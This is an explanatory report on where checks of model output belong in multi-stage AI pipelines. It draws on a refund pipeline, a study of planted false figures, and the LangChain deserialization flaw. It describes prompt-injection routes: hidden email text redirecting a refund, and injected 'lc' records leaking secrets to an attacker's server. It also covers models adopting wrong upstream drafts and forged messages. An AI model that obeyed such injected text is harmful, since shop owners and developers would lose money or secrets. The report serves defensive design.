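# Where responsibility for checking model outputs should sit in multi-stage AI pipelines

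## How a model's output becomes an action, and who could check it

A multi-stage AI pipeline is a chain of software components, often language models, that each pass their output to the next. The last component often acts outside the chain, for example by sending a payment, deleting a file or publishing a software release. If a model earlier in the chain makes a mistake, some check has to catch it before that action, and it is not obvious which component should do the checking.

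A small online shop, for example, might automate its refunds. A customer emails to say that the kettle from order 4471 arrived cracked, and asks for $38.50 back. One model reads the email and records the order number, amount and reason. A second model compares this record with the shop's refund rules and writes a decision that specifies the amount to pay and the receiving account. A payment service, ordinary software with no model in it, then sends the money.

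Each of these three components is a stage. The stage that produces a given output is the producer, and the stage that receives it is the consumer. The second model is therefore the consumer of the record and the producer of the decision. A handoff is where a producer's output becomes a consumer's input. A gate is a check, at a handoff or just before an action, that can stop or change what passes through it. It can run inside the producer, inside the consumer, or in separate code between them, and whoever maintains that code is responsible for the check in practice.

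### Four ways the refund can go wrong

The kettle email can lead to a bad payment in four ways, and each takes different information to detect.

| Fault | What it looks like here | What a gate needs in order to catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malformed output | The amount field holds "about forty dollars" | The agreed format |
| Well-formed but wrong value | The amount field holds 83.50 | The email, or the shop's record of the order |
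| Unauthorized action | $38.50 is correct, but the shop's refund period ended last week | The shop's rules, the date, the customer's identity |
| Prompt injection | The email contains hidden text telling the system to pay a different account | The origin of each value |

Malformed output is the easiest problem to catch. Two stages can share a schema, a machine-readable description of the expected format. Any stage with a copy can then reject words in a field meant for a number, without needing information about the customer or the kettle.

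The amount 83.50, however, is a valid number. A cap on refunds that would stop $8,350 would let $83.50 through. Only a comparison with the email or the order record would reveal the swapped digits, and in this pipeline only the first model receives the email. The payment service receives a few fields and can't check them against anything unless somebody connects it to the order records.

A refund can be unauthorized even when every field is accurate. The kettle did cost $38.50 and arrive cracked, but the customer wrote too late to qualify. The information needed to catch this tends to be at the other end of the pipeline, in the systems that hold accounts, dates and past refunds. By default, then, no stage has good information about both the source and what the shop permits.

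Prompt injection happens when material a model reads contains text that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, explains this weakness by comparing language models with databases. A programmer can send a database a parameterized query, which keeps the command separate from the values, so a customer's name can never run as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents all reach it as one stream of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), with no enforced boundary between them. The hostile text can be invisible to a human reader, and it can be in an image or an audio track.

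This fault differs in kind from the other three, because it is a cause and they are properties of the output. An injected instruction may produce a malformed record, a wrong amount or a forbidden payment, and then a gate for that fault has a chance of stopping it. The harder case is an injected output that is well-formed, plausible and within the rules. Nothing in the output itself then marks it off from an honest one, so a gate has to trace which values came from the email and what the email had any business deciding. (A customer who simply lies about a cracked kettle is not injecting anything. The model has read the email correctly, and the shop has an ordinary fraud problem.)

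There is some evidence on which of these faults cause damage. In August, OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, released a new edition of its list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of that edition by the security vendor Invicti, reports that the project gathered 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. This incident record counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest. Voters put prompt injection first, though raw incident counts would have left it out of the top ten. They put misinformation, OWASP's heading for wrong output that people or systems rely on, near the bottom, but it came near the top of the incident record.

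OWASP's project leads attribute the low count for injection to heavy spending on defenses. That is plausible, but public databases also miss much of what happens inside companies, so neither ranking measures how often each fault occurs. The misinformation result is still a reason not to treat this as only a security problem, since a pipeline can send the wrong sum because a model misread something, with no attacker involved.

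### What unchecked errors add up to

Suppose a longer version of the pipeline has five stages, each right 95% of the time, with independent errors and no checks. The chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten stages, it is about 60%. For all five stages to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

The 77% figure assumes that errors at different stages are independent, which is questionable because two models may well get the same confusing email wrong. If errors always fell on the same emails, all five stages would be right 95% of the time. If errors never overlapped, the figure would be 75%, so 77% is close to the worst case.

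Gates reduce uncaught errors, but their number matters as well as their quality. Suppose a gate after each of the five stages checks only that stage's work, letting through 20% of bad outputs (its false-negative rate) and blocking 2% of good ones (its false-positive rate). About 3.8% of runs then finish with an uncaught error, against 23% with no gates. A single gate with the same two rates, placed just before the payment and checking the whole result, leaves about 4.5%. It also blocks only 2% of the runs in which every stage was right, whereas the five gates together block almost 10%.

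These rates are invented, and the comparison is biased in favor of the single gate. To recognize 80% of the errors from any of five stages, the gate would need the email, the order record and the refund rules all in one place. Where it can have all three, one late check raises fewer false alarms than several early ones and is only slightly less safe. Network engineers reached a similar conclusion four decades ago.

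### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) consider a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disk may return bad data, software on either machine may garble the file while copying it between buffers, the network may lose or alter packets, and either machine may crash. The paper favors a final check over reinforcing every step. The program stores a checksum (a short number computed from the file's contents) with the file. After the transfer, B reads the copy back from its disk and recomputes the checksum, and A compares the result with the original. If they differ, the program starts again. A highly reliable network removes only one of these threats, so the program still needs the final comparison. With that comparison in place, a perfect network doesn't affect whether the copy is correct.

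"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at M.I.T., where a network verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, and programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally, after one hop's check and before the next. The source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and their owners had to correct the damage by hand from old printed listings.

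A schema check at each handoff of the refund pipeline also misses the error, because it examines data as it passes between stages, and the digits of 38.50 get swapped inside a model. Comparing the final amount with the order record just before payment catches the error whichever stage made it.

The argument also helps with double refunds. If the second model's request times out and the pipeline sends it again, the payment service may receive two valid requests. Saltzer and colleagues pointed out that a network cannot suppress these duplicates because they look like different messages to it. The application has to detect them itself, for instance by checking the order number.

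The comparison with file transfer doesn't fit refunds well in two respects. A failed file copy wastes only time, so the check can come after the transfer, but money sent to a stranger may not come back, so the shop has to check before it pays. The second difference is harder to deal with, because a checksum relies on a correct original. The order record provides one for the refund amount, but there is none for the judgment that this customer deserves a refund, so a gate can only judge that again.

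Saltzer and colleagues valued early checks for performance but left correctness to the ends. On a network that drops one message in a hundred, the chance that a whole file arrives intact falls exponentially with its length (the same arithmetic as for the five stages), and catching a loss early avoids resending the whole file. The saving is probably smaller with models, since a model that misread an email once may misread it the same way on the second try. They also called their principle "not an absolute rule" and warned that identifying the ends takes care. The payment service is the last stage in the refund pipeline, but without the order record it lacks the information to do the check, so it is not an end in their sense.

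### Design by contract

Another tradition in software engineering assigns each check to one named party. Meyer's *Applying “Design by Contract”* (1992) compares a call from one piece of software to another with hiring a courier in Paris. The client must supply a parcel of no more than 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier has no obligation to deliver it. In code, preconditions are what the caller must satisfy, and postconditions are what the called routine must then ensure. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine.

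Meyer opposed defensive programming, the habit of checking everything everywhere in case it helps, because redundant checks add code, which brings more faults and obscures the useful work. He wanted exactly one party to be responsible for ensuring each condition, and thought the choice of party should depend on what keeps the whole design simple. He also noted that the called routine often lacks the context to handle a bad request. For example, a general-purpose module can detect that a list is empty, but only its caller has the information needed to handle it.

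For the refund, the contract might require that the amount not exceed what the customer paid and that the money go to the account that paid it. The second model is the caller, so under Meyer's scheme it is responsible for meeting both conditions, and the payment service need not test them again. This is a good way to record who is responsible for what, but it doesn't justify leaving out the payment service's check. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary code can fix it, while a model that meets a condition 99 times in 100 will still break it occasionally. Meyer's own language, Eiffel, tests preconditions at run time by default, partly because even a well-tested library may have new and buggy callers, and a language model always carries the same risk as a new caller.

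Meyer conceded another gap in programs that run in parallel. A caller may check that a queue has room, and another caller may fill it before the first one acts. Two refund requests for order 4471 can conflict in the same way if both find the order unrefunded and then proceed to payment. Regardless of who is responsible for checking that the order is unrefunded, the check has to happen at the moment of payment.

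His contract also holds "between honest parties", but after a prompt injection the caller's request may reflect what the email's author wants. Moors, in *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*, later made trust a criterion for where to put a function in a network, and it should be a criterion here too. A stage can leave a check to its neighbor only if there is reason to rely on that neighbor even under attack.

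### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a user who misused a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler was kept in a system directory and had permission to write there so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

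In Hardy's view, the fault was that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. He considered adding checks to the compiler. It could refuse file names in the system directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to add each new one to the list. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and grants permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and could pass one only for a file they were allowed to access.

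The refund pipeline has the same structure. The shop gives it authority to move the shop's money, and the customer's email supplies details of where the money should go. If the pipeline can pass an account number from the email to the payment service as plain text, a stranger can have the shop's money sent to any account. A capability would replace the number with a reference to the original payment, usable only to return money to the card that made it. The second model then could not name another account even if it were fooled, though it could still approve an undeserved refund.

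Hardy remarked that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody granted the extra permission. Similarly, a model that only summarizes complaints can be harmless until someone connects its output to payments. Prompt injection makes the problem worse than it was at Tymshare, because the hostile user there could supply only a file name, while hostile text in an email can change what the model does.

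### OWASP's rule for model output

The most direct guidance is OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which describes the fault as a failure to adequately validate and sanitize a model's output before passing it to downstream components. That wording puts the duty on whoever passes the output on. The 2026 edition renumbered the entry LLM10 and, according to Respan's summary, kept this definition. Invicti reports that the entry now also covers terminals that interpret control codes in model output and programs that automatically fetch any web resource the output mentions.

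One of OWASP's scenarios is a small pipeline in which a general-purpose model passes its response, unchecked, to an extension that also offers administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. In another, a model turns a user's request into a database command that deletes every table.

The remedies in the same entry, however, assign some of the checking to the consumer. OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user, validating the responses that pass from it to backend functions, and encoding output according to its destination, such as a web page or a database query. Whoever encodes the output must know where it is going, which is easy when one team writes both stages and much harder when the consumer belongs to another company. The guidance on permissions is clearer. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* places authorization in the downstream systems, which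 should validate every request against security policy, and advises against relying on a model to decide what is allowed.

The output-handling rule covers less of the refund than its name suggests. It applies if the customer's stated reason ends up inside a database command. In OWASP's scheme, the swapped digits in 83.50 belong under misinformation, and the late refund belongs under excessive agency.

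### Four mechanisms

Designers build gates mainly from four mechanisms. A typed interface fixes which fields may cross a handoff and what kind of value each may hold. Constrained decoding can enforce this format inside the producer by blocking every token that would break it. An allowlist names the permitted actions or values, and the gate blocks everything else. A data-origin rule allows or blocks an action based on the provenance of its inputs, which is the record of where each value came from and which stages handled it. A checking model evaluates another model's output or proposed action, and has its own false-negative and false-positive rates.

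## A false figure in a four-agent financial report: when to check

The end-to-end argument favors a single check just before the action, provided the check has all the information it needs. Singh and Pawar (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Hallucination Snowball*. They planted false numbers near the start of a pipeline of four language models that writes financial reports. Checking the finished report made almost no difference, while gates at every handoff removed most of the false numbers. They concluded that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The effect they measured is large, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion.

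### From a raw number to approved prose

The pipeline's first model, the researcher, extracts figures from companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It is the only model that has the filings. The analyst computes yearly changes and ratios from the researcher's output. The writer turns the analysis into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and the reviewer checks that the narrative is internally consistent.

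The assignments come from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings, with expert answers. Singh and Pawar dropped ten questions that had no number to falsify and had a model expand the other 140 into longer analytical assignments. After the researcher finished each assignment, a script altered two or three numbers in its output, 346 in total. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The altered values were all wrong but well-formed, like the refund of 83.50.

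Their main example is Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion and the false one is $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates from the false figure that costs rose 8.3% in a year. The writer reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer can't compare any of this with the filing, and approves the text as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning." (The change is 12.8%, below the script's stated minimum, so this may be an illustration rather than one of the 346 cases.)

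An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. The correct figure, $63.1 billion, is 4% lower than that, so the writer has explained an increase where the correct figure would have given a decrease. The error has also become harder to find. Anyone with the filing can check the $71.2 billion against it, but the 8.3% appears in no filing, so a checker has to redo the calculation to see that it is wrong.

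### Detection at each stage

Singh and Pawar measured this loss by running a checking model and a matcher on the output of every stage. The checking model, GPT-4o, was told to flag suspicious claims but had no reference data. The matcher was ordinary code that compared each number with reference data and allowed a difference of 1%.

| Output checked | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the matcher | Caught by at least one |
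| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop comes when the analyst uses the figures in calculations. The reviewer makes little difference, presumably because it edits the text without transforming the numbers.

These are percentages of all 346 planted figures, including any that the later models left out of the text. In a later run of the pipeline with no checks, more than a third of the planted figures were missing from the final report. A checker can't flag a missing number, so some of GPT-4o's fall from 72.0% to 50.9% is probably due to harmless omissions. Singh and Pawar count the 82 figures (23.7%) that neither instrument caught in the final reports as having survived undetected, but some of these may also have been missing. They also give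 no false-positive rate for GPT-4o, and a model told to be suspicious may flag many correct figures too.

In a second experiment, other models checked the researcher's output, again without reference data. Llama 3 70B caught 51.4% of the planted figures, and Qwen3.5, the best of them, caught 87.0%. All the models did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, because an extra ten points on a profit margin often looks absurd, while a cost that is 13% too high looks normal at a company of Boeing's size.

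These results cast doubt on the claim about timing, because they suggest that the choice of method matters at least as much as the choice of stage. Moving GPT-4o from the first output to the last lowers detection by 21 points, but replacing the weakest model with the strongest at the first output raises it by 36 points. The matcher does nearly as well on the finished report (67.1%) as GPT-4o does on the raw figures (72.0%).

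### One check at the end, or one at every handoff

The claim about timing rests mainly on a third experiment, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash filled all four roles (GPT-4o-mini had filled them in the first). Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the pipeline: one with no checks, one with a matcher run on the finished report, and one with the same matcher run at each of the three handoffs. At each handoff, the matcher marked the figures it rejected and passed corrections to the next model.

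| Result | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted figure left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Planted figures replaced by the correct value | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The check at the end could detect a false figure but couldn't change the report, so the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% (eight figures out of 346) must be variation between runs. The gates' effect is far too large to be explained by such variation.

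Run-to-run variation is a bigger problem for the quality scores. Singh and Pawar report that the gates lowered quality by half a point, from 4.44 to 3.93. Measured against the version with no checks, the loss is 0.23. That is smaller than the 0.28 difference between the two versions without gates, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

The cause Singh and Pawar identify is more convincing. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught a planted figure (32.7%), the later models dropped the false value without replacing it with the correct one, leaving a gap in the report. The scoring measured internal consistency without access to the filings, so it could penalize the gap but not reward accuracy. Singh and Pawar suggest inserting the correct value directly instead of asking the next model to use it. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (2026) describes a checking design for AI research agents that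 offers another remedy. Its gates test each output for conflicts with the evidence and for missing information that the next step requires.

Only one of the gates' 266 interventions (0.4%) rejected a correct value, so they apparently made few mistakes of this kind. Singh and Pawar call this a false-positive rate, but it is a share of interventions rather than of correct figures. The number of planted figures that at least one gate caught is also 266, so the count may leave out any alarms about unaltered figures.

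### Timing and the power to correct

Unlike the end check, which could change nothing, the gates could change what the next model received. Singh and Pawar nevertheless describe placement as the only difference between the two. They didn't run a fairer comparison, in which the end check could hold the report or send it back to the writer with the right figures.

An end check might have done well, because each report started with two or three false figures and the check would have to find only one of them to hold the report. Someone would then have to repair the report. Early gates avoid some of that work, which is the performance benefit Saltzer and colleagues saw in early checks. When the output is a payment, though, the last gate may only have to hold it.

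There is separate evidence that detection achieves little without the power to act. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built a layer that intercepts messages between agents, splits them into single claims, and blocks or returns the false ones. When they planted a falsehood, it stayed out of the final output in 2.2% of runs with no defense. With detection running on every message but blocking switched off, it stayed out in 3.1%, and the system used almost five times as many tokens. Checking every message without blocking therefore achieved about as little as the end check. The complete layer at its strictest setting kept the falsehood out in about 94% of runs in their main tests.

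There is still a reasonable case for checking early. The matcher found fewer planted figures in later outputs even though its reference data stayed the same, and omission probably explains only some of that decline. A gate before the analyst can also prevent a false cost from becoming a false growth rate. In the third experiment, early gates that could correct errors worked well, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from checking early.

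### What the gates compared the figures with

The matcher in the first experiment had three kinds of reference data: the experts' answers, the passages of the filings that support those answers, and the researcher's output from before the script altered it. Singh and Pawar describe the gates in the third experiment as the same kind of matcher, with a 2% tolerance, and list no separate reference data for them.

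A deployed pipeline would have the filings but not the experts' answers, since with those it would hardly need the researcher. The third kind of reference can't exist outside an experiment, because the researcher's earlier output is a good reference only if the error enters after the researcher has finished. When the researcher agent itself misreads a filing, its output contains the misreading, and comparing that output with itself can't reveal it. The gates' results are therefore closer to an upper limit on performance in deployment than to a forecast of it.

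Checking a figure against the filings alone would be a weaker test than checking it against the selected passages. A long filing contains thousands of numbers, including last year's cost and the cost of one division or another. If the researcher copies one of those by mistake, a gate that only looks for a match would accept it. To catch the error, the gate must be given the company, year and line of the accounts that the assignment called for. The check is easier in the refund pipeline, because the order number leads to one record with one amount paid.

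*From Trajectories to Evidence* lists the kinds of evidence a gate can use: the source paper, the state of the code repository, tool output, execution logs and measured results. Most of these exist independently of the producer's account of its work. The design also withholds the producer's private reasoning from the checkers, so they have to judge the output against the evidence.

### Multiplying the escape rates

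Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors get through a gated pipeline. Their three gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted figures, so the shares that escaped were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. They multiply these:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The formula predicts that 10.6% of the planted figures get past all three gates. Like the five-stage calculation, it assumes independence, meaning that each gate catches the same share of what earlier gates missed as it catches overall. The paper's results show that this assumption fails, since the three gates together caught only 76.9% of the figures, barely more than the first gate alone, and 23.1% got past.

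The first gate caught 261 false figures and missed 85. If the gates were independent, the second would have caught about 44 of those 85, and the third about four more. The two together caught only five. All three gates missed the other 80, or 23.1% of the 346 false figures, which is more than twice the share expected if the gates were independent.

This isn't surprising, since all three gates ran the same code on the same kind of data. If the matcher fails on a number once because of its format or units, it will probably fail on it again. Gates that use different methods can also miss the same errors, for example if a human reviewer tends to miss the same actions as a checking model.

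A second problem with the escape rates is that the third gate's 10.7% catch rate is a share of all 346 planted figures, though only about a quarter of them were still in the writer's text when that gate ran. If a gate can catch only what is still there, the third gate caught about 43% of what remained. Singh and Pawar read the 89.3% escape rate as proof that errors are almost impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative, and use it to explain why the end check failed, but most of the figures counted as escapes were no longer in the text.

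They compare their predicted 10.6% with the 16.2% of planted figures that remained in the final reports, and attribute the gap to changes in number format. But a figure can get past every gate and still disappear because the writer leaves it out. If the 23.1% that the gates missed had stayed in at the same rate as in the pipeline with no checks (60.7%), about 14% would have reached the final report, close to the measured 16.2%. The formula therefore probably counts some of the writer's omissions as catches by the gates.

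The formula therefore gives no good reason to expect that more gates of the same kind will keep reducing errors, and the prediction of 8% to 12% survival for a gated pipeline with six agents has little support. The advice to put the first gate at the first handoff is better supported, but the design partly guaranteed that result, because every planted error entered immediately before that gate. The first gate can't catch errors introduced later, such as a wrong division by the analyst or a supply chain problem invented by the writer.

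Real failures are also more complicated than the planted ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs of agent systems and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first visible symptom. In 26 of the runs, a second, causally independent fault also contributed, so a gate that caught only the first would have left the other in place.

Model-based gates can also be slow and expensive, which is another reason to avoid redundant ones. Singh and Pawar's three gates made no model calls and added about 0.9 seconds in total, but *Sherlock* (2025), a study of where to put checks in agent workflows, found that a single model-based check could multiply running time by up to 28.9 and cost by up to 53.2. Xie and colleagues reduced token use by fully checking uncertain claims only when the claims came from agents that summarize or decide for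 the others. This kept the planted falsehood out of 93% of runs, compared with 94% when they checked every uncertain claim, and used a little over half as many tokens per successful run.

### Whether later models repair the error

The reviewer in the Boeing example could not detect the false cost because it had no source to compare it with. This leaves open whether later models would correct such errors by themselves if they had more information.

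Giving an agent the role of reviewer does not ensure that it will catch a false claim. Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of the first agent in six widely used agent frameworks. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in setups with explicit reviewers or quality-assurance agents. In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, a falsehood planted in the coordinator spread to all the agents, but one planted in a single worker had infection rates of only 9.7% and 15.9%.

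*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in tests of three Qwen models in six workflows, on questions that require combining several documents. A factual error in the input shared by all the agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. An error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The financial pipeline resembles the first case, since every later stage depends on the researcher's figures. A gate on information that many stages rely on is likely to be more useful than one on a single agent's contribution.

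In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three models revise an answer in turn, each receiving the original prompt and all earlier answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the third. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later models deleted or wrongly "corrected" good claims.

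Their averages suggest that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and Llama 3 70B always third, so some of the improvement may only reflect a better-scoring model at the end. That can't explain all of the improvement, because chains that ended with GPT-5.3 still scored 0.326 and 0.338. The difference between this task and the financial one probably matters too. These models were improving one answer to a question they could all read, whereas the analyst and the writer were building new claims on figures they couldn't check.

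Errors in tool calls are less likely to be repaired. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports an experiment that altered one argument in an agent's tool call. The share of tasks with errors rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among runs in which the agent made at least one call and every call passed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In more than half of the tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument.

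A model can follow a wrong message even when it has the right evidence. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a single handoff. One model drafted an answer, and a second received the draft along with the evidence needed to answer. They ran the second model with and without the draft. It answered 2,667 cases correctly without the draft but got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong with it, and the rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 reversals they examined, the second model had adopted the draft's specific wrong answer.

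Telling the second model to prioritize the evidence didn't help, and neither did having it answer once before it received the draft. In its written reasoning, the model often cited the correct evidence and then followed the draft anyway. Giving the financial reviewer the filings would therefore help less than expected. It may be safer to have a model extract the figure again without access to the first version and have ordinary code compare the two, although Gong and colleagues didn't test this.

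They did test what a gate should do after it detects a wrong draft. Pointing to the exact location of the error helped the second model most, more than a general warning did. Deleting the draft is riskier, because a mistaken gate throws away most of the value of a correct draft. In a test on writing database queries, deleting a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points, while deleting a correct one lowered it by more than 20. A gate that deletes drafts in that test has to be right about 66% of the time to break even. On a set of document questions, where deleting wrong drafts gained only 1.7 points, it has to be right about 94% of the time.

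## LangChain's serialization flaw: what a typed interface can and cannot check

All 346 false figures in the financial report were well-formed numbers, so a check on format alone would have passed them. Format checks can still limit what a producer passes on. Until December 2025, LangChain, a widely used open-source library for building applications on language models, had a flaw that such a check could easily miss because the data involved was well-formed. The code that received the data treated it as one of LangChain's own trusted objects.

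### Parsing once

The first model in the refund pipeline outputs text. With a typed interface, a parser at the handoff reads this text once and tries to build an object with fixed fields: a whole number for the order, a decimal for the amount, and a reason. If a field is missing or has the wrong type, the parser builds nothing and the run stops. The next stage accepts only the finished object.

The parser should read the text only once, because if a gate checks the text and then forwards it as text, the next stage has to parse it again, perhaps by different rules. JSON, the usual format for such records, doesn't reliably prevent a producer from listing the amount twice. Some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last, so a gate could approve $38.50 while the payment service sends $83.50.

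The producer can enforce part of the format through constrained decoding. OpenAI says its *Structured Outputs* feature, for example, returns every required field and no value from outside a fixed list. Whichever stage enforces the format, the protection depends on how narrow the types are. If the reason is a free-text field, any string is valid, including a paragraph of instructions aimed at the second model. If it is a choice between "damaged," "late," "wrong item" and "other," an injected email can at most make the first model choose the wrong one. The shop loses some detail, because the model may file a kettle that gives electric shocks under "other."

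*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) turns this into a general defense by splitting an agent in two. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted material, and a privileged agent selects the actions. The two may exchange only the data types that the application's designer chooses from a short list, which includes integers and booleans (true-or-false values). Free text may not pass because, unlike an integer, it could contain a command.

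This keeps out instructions but not wrong values. An injected email could still make the quarantined agent report 83 instead of 38, or "true" when asked whether the kettle arrived broken. If the privileged agent pays whenever the answer is "true", that answer is enough to get the attacker paid.

### How plain data became a trusted object

LangChain represents messages, prompts and connections to models as objects in a program's memory. To store or transmit an object, the program converts it to text (serialization) and later rebuilds it (deserialization). Text that describes a LangChain object can look like an ordinary record with the same contents, so LangChain marked its objects with a reserved key, "lc". When the loading code found this key, it built the object that the record described. Otherwise it returned plain data.

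The mistake was in the functions that write records out as text. Ordinary records can contain any key, and these functions copied them unchanged even when one of the keys was "lc." When the program loaded the text again, it built an object from what had been plain data.

A model's output could trigger this. Model responses in LangChain have free-form fields for extra information, which LangChain's advisory, reproduced in OSV's public database of software flaws as *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), describes as the most common route of attack. An attacker uses prompt injection to make the model put a record with the reserved key in one of these fields. The application saves the response during routine work, such as streaming events or keeping a chat history. When it later loads its own saved text, it builds the object the attacker described.

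A schema check on the response would not necessarily have helped, because the record was valid JSON and a schema that allows arbitrary data in a field would accept it.

An attacker could use this flaw to steal secrets, such as passwords for other services. LangChain represented a secret with one kind of marked record, and by default its loading code filled in that record from the program's environment variables, where developers often keep secrets. Attackers could also make the program build objects from LangChain's trusted packages with settings they chose. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher Yarden Porat found the flaw, identified a class that makes a web request as soon as the program builds it. Attackers could direct that request to their own server and collect a secret without seeing the model's reply. Cyata did not find a way to run arbitrary code through loading alone.

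Porat reported the flaw on December 4, 2025, and its public record, CVE-2025-68664, appeared on December 23. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, later rated it 8.2, on the assumption that the damage would stay within the vulnerable component.

No known attack has used this reported flaw. GCVE (2025), another public database, includes a December 24 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists a proof of concept but no active exploitation. Cyata reports no real attack either. But the potential exposure was large, because Cyata counted 12 vulnerable routes through common features and put LangChain's downloads at about 98 million in the preceding month.

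### The repair on the writing side and the loading side

LangChain fixed the writing functions by adding an escape. If an ordinary record contains the reserved key, they now wrap the record to mark it as plain data. The loading code removes the wrapper and returns the contents without building anything. This separates data from instructions in roughly the way a parameterized query does for a database.

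It also made three changes to loading. The loading code now checks each class against an allowlist, which by default covers only LangChain's core library. Unless a developer permits it, the code no longer fills in secrets from the environment or loads templates written in Jinja2, a template language that can run code.

The missing check belonged in the serializer, because only the serializer had the information to make it. In memory, a LangChain message and an ordinary record are different types, so the serializer can tell them apart. Once both are text with the same key, the loading code can't tell which is which. Cyata attributes the bug to "the absence of code" in the serializer. The bug had been there for two and a half years, and Porat nearly missed it because he was auditing the loading function, where the damage happens.

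In Meyer's terms, the serializer had to meet the postcondition that plain data comes back as plain data. The loading code relied on this, which seemed reasonable when the same library had written the text. But Meyer's preference for a single responsible party would have been risky here. The allowlist and safer defaults can't restore the distinction between data and objects once it is lost, but they reduce the damage when the serializer fails to preserve it.

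OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), a May advisory with a severity of 8.2, describes another fault in the writer, which let some crafted records avoid the new escaping. It also reports that three older LangChain features still loaded data with the broadest allowlist, so a crafted record that reached them could become any object on that list. LangChain narrowed the loading rules further and deprecated the three features.

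The same advisory contains the best evidence here for typed interfaces. Applications are unlikely to be exposed if they force incoming data into a fixed schema before passing it to LangChain, for instance by reducing a user's message to a plain string. The attack requires a nested record to remain intact until loading, and a plain string can't hold one as structured data.

LangChain's JavaScript version had the same gap in its serializer, and OSV's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) lists the severity as 8.6. Its loading code could already build only the classes listed in its import maps, which GCVE's *GHSA-R399-636X-V7F6* (2025) gives as the reason LangChain added no separate allowlist there. But the import maps didn't protect secrets, so the fix included the same escaping and the same change to the default for secrets.

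### What the list of permitted objects leaves unchecked

An allowlist of classes controls which objects the loading code may build, but not the settings inside them. A permitted connection to a model can contain the address of an attacker's server, and the loading code will restore that address because it is designed to restore settings. LangChain's *load* documentation, as of October 2026, still labels the default allowlist "unsafe" for untrusted data. LangChain therefore advises developers to treat saved objects as "executable configuration rather than plain text" and to avoid loading them from untrusted sources.

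For developers who must deserialize untrusted data anyway, LangChain recommends permitting only chat messages and calls this option safe. It is safe in the sense that building a message doesn't contact a server or run other risky code. But the May advisory lists forged messages in a stored chat history among the realistic consequences of the later flaw, and a model may follow a forged message as an instruction. Such a message has a permitted class and valid fields, so a typed interface can't detect the forgery unless the object also carries a reliable record of who wrote it.

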